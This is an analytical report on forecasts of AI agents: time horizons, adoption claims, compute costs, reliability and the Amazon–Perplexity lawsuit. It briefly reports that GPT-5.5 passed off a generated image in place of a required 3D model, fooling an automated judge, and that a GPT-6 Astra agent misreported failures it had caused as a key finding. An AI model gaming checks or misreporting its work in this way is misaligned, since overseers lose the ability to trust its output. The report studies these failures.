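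METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside the AI companies are lower than METR's too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. That puts their horizon on OpenAI's own work at roughly two to four hours, compared with METR's 27. Results varied widely by type of task. Agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

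The gap is wider if the agent has to succeed 80% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted a general index of model ability into METR-style hours and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times the length of the tasks on which OpenAI's agents reached 80%, which was about 12 minutes.

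Naam answers several objections, including that the index may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that people may have given the agents some impossible tasks. Impossible tasks would matter most, because even a perfect agent can't reach 80% if a quarter of its tasks can't be done. Still, 12 minutes and 27 hours are so far apart that a forecaster has to decide which one to start from when making predictions about offices.

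In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it reported that it had done so. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for direction and sets no success rate, so agents that finish under half of shorter tasks unaided can meet it. Kurzweil's forecast of eyeglass displays also passed because a few working examples were enough. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is harder to meet that way.

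### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Because the scenario included numbers, its writers could check its accuracy. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. They later added that data up to July put the pace nearer 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

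Individual results differed widely from the average. In the scenario, AI scores 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects, but the actual best score was 74.5%. The forecast ratio is only 1.1, but models had started at 72%, so they gained 2.5 points instead of the forecast 13. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

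Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a separate survey with a similar pattern. Respondents expected the best model to score 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, but it scored 81%. They also predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts less generously than Kurzweil graded his, which makes its grades easier to believe. During 2025 its members came to expect slower progress, but in 2026 their forecasts moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably outperform the best human AI researchers during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member,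 had given that an even chance of happening before 2029.

The November revision rests largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven part of the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can't yet tell whether this revision will hold up better than the METR researcher's did.

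Two broader records are mixed. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is 48% correct, close to Muehlhauser's 45% for Kahn and Wiener, although the report's forecasts reached only a year ahead. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay forecasting artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do, by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

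| Capability forecast | Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 3 | 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | None; Brier score 0.95 |
| Experts, 2022 | 3 | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 | None; Brier score 0.84 |
| Seven-month trend, extended from March 2025 | 1.7 | About 7 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | 0.3 |
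| AI 2027, April 2025 | Under 1 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 1.1, or 5 counting only the gain |
| METR researcher, January 2026 | 1 | 24 hours by end of 2026 | 27 hours in November | 0.9 so far |
| METR researcher, February 2026 | Under 1 | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | 27 hours in November | Over 3.7 so far |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1 | Research intern by September 2026 | Met on OpenAI's definition | None |
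| OpenAI, 2025 | 2.5 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not due | Unscored |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | About 1 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Not due | Unscored |

### Forecasts of agents at work

In the best-known forecast about agents at work, the January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, OpenAI's chief executive wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and have a real effect on what companies produce (Altman, 2025). NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year* (2025) quoted the sentence but opened by reporting that agents "will" join. Trade articles had made the forecasts for smart glasses sound more certain in the same way.

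Altman's forecast was hedged with "may" and "first", so it was unlikely to prove wrong. Agents did join some workplaces, especially in programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by early 2026. The evidence for his claim about companies' output was weaker. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer on tasks for which they could use AI tools. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI doubled their coding speed. The tools had improved since the trial, but people's estimates of their own speed are weaker evidence than a trial.

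AI 2027 forecast 2025 more accurately. It predicted that personal assistants that could order food or fill in a spreadsheet would struggle to find many users that year, and they did.

In September 2024, Marc Benioff, the head of the business software company Salesforce, set a goal of a billion agents on the company's Agentforce product by the end of 2025. By December 2025, Salesforce had signed about 18,500 Agentforce deals, roughly half of them paid. Reaching a billion would have taken an average of about 54,000 agents per deal. Even 1,000 per deal would have produced only 18.5 million. Counting every conversation as a separate agent would shrink the gap, but the target would then measure chats instead of agents. A target is partly a sales pitch, so it is weaker evidence about forecasters than an analyst's estimate.

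Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, forecast in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code, but if he meant all programmers' code, the forecast had plainly failed by September 2025. That October, he argued that it had already come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. Anthropic's securities filing gives firmer evidence, and Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's code contributions at over 90% for September 2026. That is 12 to 15 months later than Amodei forecast, though Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier. Because the forecast came true first, and perhaps late, at the company that makes the tool, it is weak evidence of when other firms will follow.

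Gartner's forecasts from June 2025 aren't due yet. It expected companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. It also expected 33% of business software to include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024, and agents to make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own, up from none.

The growth rate in the software forecast, at least 140% a year from a tiny base, is close to what Juniper expected for smart glasses in 2013. But software companies can add an agent to a product that customers already have, so the forecast could come true even if few people use the agents. Gartner itself complained that many vendors were relabelling chatbots as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents really did. The forecast about decisions may never be scored, because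 nobody counts the decisions made in an ordinary working day.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more cautious. In an October 2025 interview he objected to talk of a "year of agents" and expected a "decade of agents", because he thought fixing their shortcomings, such as their inability to keep learning on the job, would take about that long. Three months later he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand in November to having agents do about 80% of it in December. His forecast was about agents that could work like an employee, so this doesn't refute it, but it suggests that progress may be uneven. Agents may take hold in programming first, as wearables did on the wrist.

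| Adoption forecast | Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benioff, 2024 | 1.3 | A billion agents by end of 2025 | No count; about 18,500 deals | Probably over 50 |
| Altman, January 2025 | 1 | First agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | Coding agents did join; little sign of the wider effect in 2025 | None |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Up to 0.5 | AI writes 90% of code | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026; far lower elsewhere in 2025 | None; late or wrong |
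| AI 2027, April 2025 | Under 1 | Consumer agents struggle to find users in 2025 | They struggled | None; correct |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Under 1 | OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion | 0.9 |
| Gartner, June 2025 | 2.5 | Over 40% of agent projects cancelled by end of 2027 | Not due | Unscored |
| Gartner, June 2025 | 3 | Agents in 33% of business software and making 15% of work decisions by 2028 | Not due | Unscored |
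| Karpathy, October 2025 | 10 | Working agents take a decade | Not due | Unscored |

### Accounts, regular users and unreviewed work

Official surveys measure the use of AI in general better than the use of agents. Around the end of 2025, about 18% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Both figures cover every kind of AI, so the share of firms using agents can't have been higher and was probably much lower. The American figure had been about 10% until the bureau widened its question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any part of the business. A forecaster who compared the 10% with the 18% would see a boom that came mostly from the change in wording. IDC's total for head-worn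 devices similarly depended on whether it included glasses without a display.

The consumer figures for 2026 are large, but they count accounts rather than use. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. OpenAI opened Dots to $20 subscribers only on 2 December, so it is too early to tell how many people will use them.

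Account sign-ups are more comparable to headset purchases than to regular use. About a third of Quest buyers and at most 5% of Rabbit R1 buyers remained regular users. At rates between 5% and a third, 10 million Muse accounts would mean 500,000 to 3.3 million regular users. The true share could be higher, since a phone agent isn't another device to wear and charge. It could also be lower, because people who paid $299 for glasses have more reason to keep trying than people who signed up out of curiosity.

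People who use agents regularly may still supervise their work. Engineers at Anthropic direct Claude and review what it writes, so the 90% counts code that people are still responsible for. A Dot asks its owner before it takes a sensitive step. OpenAI's 46% comes closer to measuring delegation, but a researcher may still check the result when an agent finishes a task without help. How much checking people can safely drop depends on how reliable agents become. Gartner's forecast that agents will make 15% of daily work decisions by 2028 is about unreviewed work, so Muse's accounts and Claude Code's revenue can't show whether it is right.

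## Will computing power, electricity or cost hold agents back?

Forecasts like Gartner's assume that firms can get enough computing power to run their agents at a price they will pay. Wearable computers depended on batteries in much the same way, and batteries improved far more slowly than chips. Agents could face a similar limit if the supply of chips, memory, electricity or skilled people to check the work lags behind.

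### Chips and memory

Computing power is the least likely of the three to hold agents back. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter is about 2.5 times what it was a year earlier, so it doubles every nine months. That is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

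The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 by Epoch AI's measure, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because it also depends on memory and the links between chips, which newer chips have improved a lot. Memory matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it uses stored data about everything it has read so far. This data sits in fast memory beside the processor, and long sessions strain that memory, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Operators then have to move data to slower memory or disks and fetch it back efficiently. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

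Memory is also scarce, and IDC expects supply to stay tight beyond 2027. An agent that works for hours uses far more memory than a chatbot answering one question, so the shortage will probably raise the price of long tasks most.

### Electricity

In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* was comparing their power use to New York state's.

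Electricity is still a small part of the cost of an agent. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion. Spread over five years, the capital costs come to $7 billion a year. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $770 million a year if the site ran at full power, so doubling the price would add only about a tenth to the combined annual cost.

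Getting power to a site is harder than paying for it, because a new substation or transmission line can take years to build. Builders have kept up so far. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Computing per watt is the closest counterpart to the battery figure. Epoch AI studied more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that each year the leading systems' performance grew 2.5-fold while their power needs doubled. Each watt therefore delivered only about 25% more computing each year. At that rate, computing per watt would grow about ninefold in a decade, compared with 2.7-fold for batteries in the 1990s.

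Most of the growth must therefore come from more power. If AI draws 30 gigawatts now and that doubles every year, it will reach 350 gigawatts in three and a half years, about a tenth of the world's present average generation. Grid connections would probably slow this growth before then. Money might slow it too, since Epoch AI expected the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

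### What one task costs

At each step, an agent's model reads its instructions, everything it has done so far and the latest result from its tools, then writes its next move. Developers pay for the tokens it reads and, at a higher rate, for those it writes. The cost of an attempt therefore depends on the tokens per step, the number of steps and the price per token. Failed attempts and checking add to the total.

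Suppose a programming job would take a skilled person two hours and an agent 100 steps. (Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the summary of a conference talk, gives a range of 20 to 100.) The agent starts by reading 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step it writes 1,000 tokens and gets back 1,000 tokens of results, so its history grows by 2,000. At the last step it reads 218,000 tokens, and over the whole job it reads 11.9 million, of which all but 218,000 are tokens it has already read in earlier steps.

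Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At the full price, reading alone would cost $95. Providers avoid most of this cost by caching, which means storing the history and charging much less to reuse it. Reusing stored text on Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens. Storing new text costs 1.25 times the normal reading price on the other models in Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the table assumes the same for Fable 5.2. The prices for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The table also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, though in practice the numbers would differ.

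| Model | Storing 218,000 new tokens | Rereading 11.7 million tokens | Writing 100,000 tokens | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.18 | $2.34 | $4.00 | $8.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.09 | $2.34 | $2.00 | $5.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.73 | $11.68 | $5.00 | $19.41 |

METR (2026) values skilled machine-learning labour at $150 an hour, so the two-hour job costs $300 when a person does it. An attempt by Fable 5.2 costs less than 3% of that.

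In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) accounts for failures by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If Fable 5.2 succeeds half the time, a success costs about $17. This assumes that a second attempt has the same chance as the first, which often isn't true. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third. Paying for more attempts at the tasks it always failed would be a waste.

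Someone also has to check whether the agent succeeded. Suppose it gets one attempt, a programmer spends 20 minutes checking the result, and the programmer does the job by hand if the agent failed. The expected cost is $8.52 + $50 + 0.5 × $300, or about $209, which saves nearly a third. If checking takes an hour, the total is about $309, more than the $300 it costs to do the job by hand. Even free tokens would only bring the total down to $300.

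Token prices matter more for lower-paid work. At $20 an hour, the same two hours of work cost $40, and using the agent costs about $35, including a 20-minute check. A firm is unlikely to reorganise its work to save $5, but it might if a cheaper model could do the job.

### Do long tasks become too expensive?

Cost grows faster than task length because the agent rereads its history at every step, and that history keeps getting longer. On the same assumptions, Fable 5.2 would cost about $21 for 200 steps and $58 for 400, which is nearly seven times the cost of 100 steps. Agents can reduce the rereading by summarising their history or handing parts of the job to other agents, but they may lose information they need.

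Failures raise the cost further, by an amount that depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In the simplest form of METR's curve, an agent succeeds on one in five tasks that are four times as long as its time horizon, so each success costs as much as five attempts. If the agent instead has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work, it succeeds on only 1 in 16 tasks of that length. At eight times the horizon, it succeeds on 1 in 256, compared with 1 in 9 on METR's curve. A firm can avoid most of this extra cost by giving agents only tasks well inside their horizon, but then it gets less from them than the headline figures imply.

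In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that part of the growth in time horizons came from spending more. He used a METR chart of the task length each model could handle at different budgets, and divided each budget by the hours the task would take a human. At their cheapest, agents cost from 40 cents to $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for an engineer. They cost much more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could handle. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected real uses to lag increasingly behind the time-horizon trend.

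These hourly costs are probably too high. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older, more expensive model. His method also tends to inflate the costs, because it divides an agent's full budget by its time horizon. Agents don't spend the full budget on every task, and the budget has to cover tasks longer than the time horizon. In the worked example, an attempt costs about $4 per hour of human work. That figure depends on the assumed number of tokens, but even ten times as much would be well below an engineer's wage.

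The total bill can also rise because agents take on bigger jobs, which would cost more for people to do too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a rise in agents' cost relative to a person doing the same job. Only a rise in relative cost makes agents less competitive.

METR's *expenditure horizon* measures that competition directly. It is the budget at which people start to give better value than agents. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Estimates from two experienced contributors implied that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400. METR then spent more than $10,000 on agent runs that started from the March 2026 record. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found no real improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, but people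 became better value at a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000.

The agents' own tokens were a minor expense. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thought a better setup would need fewer. METR thinks progress plateaued early because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and more computing power gains little once they have found those. The result covers one contest, and both companies have released stronger models since July.

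### Shortages and prices

A weak battery shortens the running time of every pair of glasses, whereas a chip shortage limits how many agents can run. The agents that do run work as well as they would if chips were plentiful, and as prices rise, computing time goes to the most valuable jobs. Providers already charge by urgency. Anthropic charges double for a version of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, and halves its prices for batches of work that can wait.

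The contrast isn't complete, because a provider that is short of chips can also make each agent worse by giving everyone a smaller model or a lower usage limit.

A more pessimistic view is that demand will grow faster than supply and push prices up until many of the uses that forecasters expect are unaffordable. Some of the evidence from 2026 supports this. In November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as still outstripping supply. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, demand would use up a year's growth in agent capacity in 2.2 months. OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users and don't pay for their tokens, so demand elsewhere is surely growing more slowly. But Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both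 faster than the amount of computing power sold each quarter is growing. Either the two companies are taking a growing share of new chips or they are paying more for them, and either would be a sign of scarcity.

So far, however, list prices have fallen. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, still costs $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, nearly twice the price of the much stronger Fable 5.2. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But METR's review quotes research finding that the best available performance keeps requiring higher spending, even as older abilities become cheap. Scarcity is therefore more likely to delay the newest and longest uses of agents than to stop the ordinary ones.

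### The slowest input

The table converts the growth rates to yearly multiples. The time horizon comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Battery energy per kilogram, since 2000 | About 1.02 times |
| Battery energy per kilogram, 1990s | 1.1 times |
| Laptop processor speed, 1990s | 1.8 times |
| Computing per watt, leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | About 1.25 times |
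| AI computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Record for computing power at one site, since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times |
| Time horizon of the best public models | About 10 times |

The time horizon is outgrowing agent capacity by a factor of about 2.2 a year, compared with 1.6 a year for processors and batteries in the 1990s. If the computing a task needs grows in proportion to its length, the number of frontier-length tasks that can run at once will roughly halve every year, even though their total hours of work will more than quadruple. But data centres can add chips and electricity, while a bigger battery would make smart glasses too heavy to wear.

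None of these rows includes the time of the people who check the work, which hardly grows. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed automated tests. In November Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Checking can therefore limit agents even if computing is free. In the earlier example, a check took 20 minutes and half the attempts failed. If the agent eventually succeeds at every job, the programmer spends 40 minutes on checks for each two-hour job and can do at most three times as much work as by hand. Raising the success rate to 90% lifts the limit to 5.4 times. Any further large gain requires faster checks.

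Checking is an easier limit to overcome than the battery, because some kinds of work can be checked faster. Tests catch many errors in code without anyone reading it, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 checks its own work. But even in the NanoGPT contest, where a training run takes under two minutes and a clock measures the result, METR thought only about 70% of the best models' improvements met the maintainer's standard for inclusion. Legal advice and business plans have no similarly quick measure, and a person may need almost as long to judge them as to write them.

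## Do reliability, trust and consent limit agents as acceptance limited glasses?

Others besides the people who check an agent's work can hold it back. Users may refuse to give it their passwords, shops may refuse to serve it, and insurers may refuse to cover its mistakes. Some wearers and bystanders also rejected head-worn computers. Some of the obstacles to agents closely resemble those refusals, but others have no counterpart in the history of glasses.

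### Reliability

A firm that gave an agent with METR's 27-hour time horizon tasks of that length, and didn't check the results, would get bad work half the time and wouldn't know which half. In the simplest form of METR's curve, that agent succeeds 95% of the time on tasks that take a person about 1.4 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes.

Long jobs are hard because errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the job, it finishes 90% of 10-step jobs but only 37% of 100-step jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To finish 95% of the 100-step jobs, it would have to get 99.95% of its steps right.

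The usual reply is that a wrong step rarely ruins a job because agents notice and fix their mistakes. The table gives the chance of finishing the job if the agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs some of its errors.

| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 37% |

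Repairing errors helps a great deal, but if an agent fixes nine errors in ten, a job ten times as long cancels the whole gain. Agents can also repair only the errors they detect, and outside programming there is often no test to reveal them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for Epoch AI. The agent gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models.

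Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps in Anthropic's newest model are no longer simple errors or invented facts, and so are harder to describe. They are probably also harder for users to anticipate.

A second AI system can only partly check the first. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes agents doing freelance projects while a separate "critic" agent reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back, which improved the results. The Center also built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on older models. When the judge graded GPT-5.5, it accepted 17.9% of the projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it passed fell below the human evaluators' standard.

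In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, and it used an image generator to make a good-looking picture instead. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and agents are still worst at that kind of computer work. Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard* reports that when two laboratories' models failed the same task in tests of how well agents follow company policies, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells AI evaluation, so it has an interest in the problem, but the result is still a reason not to treat a second model as an independent check.

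### Agents doing paid work

The freelance projects come from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in a paper of the same name in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. An agent does the whole project, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

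| Model | Published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November scores come from Anthropic. The best score rose more than 16-fold in about 13 months, so the earlier 2.5% was not a lasting limit. But a client who used Fable 5.2 for all 240 projects would still have to review every one and reject about 141.

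The time horizon doesn't help the client choose which projects to hand over to agents. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate was no lower on projects that take people longer. Agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because each comes with a complete brief and input files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to track real usefulness, but argue that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession.

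Epoch AI's own test, which no model had passed by November, is closer to ordinary office work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, list them among the month's projects in *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee, which Hong and colleagues count as failure because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work.

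Firms that already use agents work around the problem by keeping the jobs short. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, ten steps in a row succeed about 90% of the time. Between April and November 2025, for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had one in production or in a pilot. Of these 86 people's agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. People check the output of 74% of these agents.

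One team's agent helps clinicians obtain approval from health insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary and identifies risks, in an order that the team set and the agent can't change. The team learns of some mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated copy of the system with strict automated checks.

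Agents remain useful despite these restrictions. Among builders who had compared their agent with other software or human workers, 83% preferred the agent. Many agents take minutes to respond, but interviewees said that was still about ten times faster than a person. The sample leans towards success, since it covers working deployments and relies partly on the researchers' own contacts. The data are also a year old, and at the time the best agents could do only 2.5% of the freelance projects, so some teams have probably loosened the limits since. Pan and colleagues think human checks may still last as a deliberate design choice.

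Agents' reliability problems only partly resemble those of glasses. A dim display or a flat battery spoiled every use of the device, and the wearer noticed at once. An agent's failures vary by task and can go unnoticed. But a firm can keep using an agent for the tasks it does well and take back the rest, while the wearer of a heavy headset can't avoid its weight. Epoch AI removed simple chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

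### Will users hand over their accounts?

People who took off Google Glass were mostly worried about what others would think. Agent users have no audience, so they worry instead about what the agent might do with their email account or bank card. Businesses take a similar risk: Pan and colleagues found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data. Teams limit the possible damage by giving agents read-only access, or only the permissions their users already have.

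Consumer agents mostly rely on approval steps, which become less effective as the agents improve. Suppose an agent asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 200 is wrong. Its owner sees a wrong request about once a week, after approving nearly 200 good ones, and is unlikely to be reading carefully by then. If the agent improves to one wrong request in 2,000, that drops to about one every two months. The agent makes far fewer mistakes, but the owner probably catches a smaller share of them.

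Programmers have already moved away from approving every step. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have replaced approval with supervision. Programming is a favourable case because programmers can usually undo an agent's changes, which isn't possible with a sent email.

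Distrust doesn't seem to stop people from using AI tools, either. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of these tools and 33% trusted it, yet 84% were using them or planned to.

The comparison with glasses mostly fails here. Most Quest owners stopped using the headset, while programmers who keep using Claude Code give it more freedom. The figures leave out people who gave up on Claude Code, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. An agent's owner can also extend trust gradually, starting with access to a calendar and adding a bank card a year later, whereas a person in a restaurant either wore Glass or didn't.

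### Websites, customers and people who never agreed

Agents and camera glasses are most alike in how they affect bystanders. In the clearest case so far, the bystander is a company, Amazon. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant in its "user-agent string", a label browsers send to websites, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

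Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers, and its Californian equivalent. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) summarises Amazon's complaint that Perplexity didn't disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and wouldn't stop when asked. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stay out while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, even if Amazon's customers had given theirs.

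The Ninth Circuit appeals court, which covers the western United States, reversed that order on 4 August. The judges explained that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). On these facts, the court held that the user, not Perplexity or its Assistant, visits Amazon (Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first federal appeals court ruling on agents under this law.

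The judges' reasoning may not extend to more independent agents, because they stressed that the Assistant relies on its user's direction. A Dot works on its own cloud computer and can act before its owner asks, so a court could well decide differently about it. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them.

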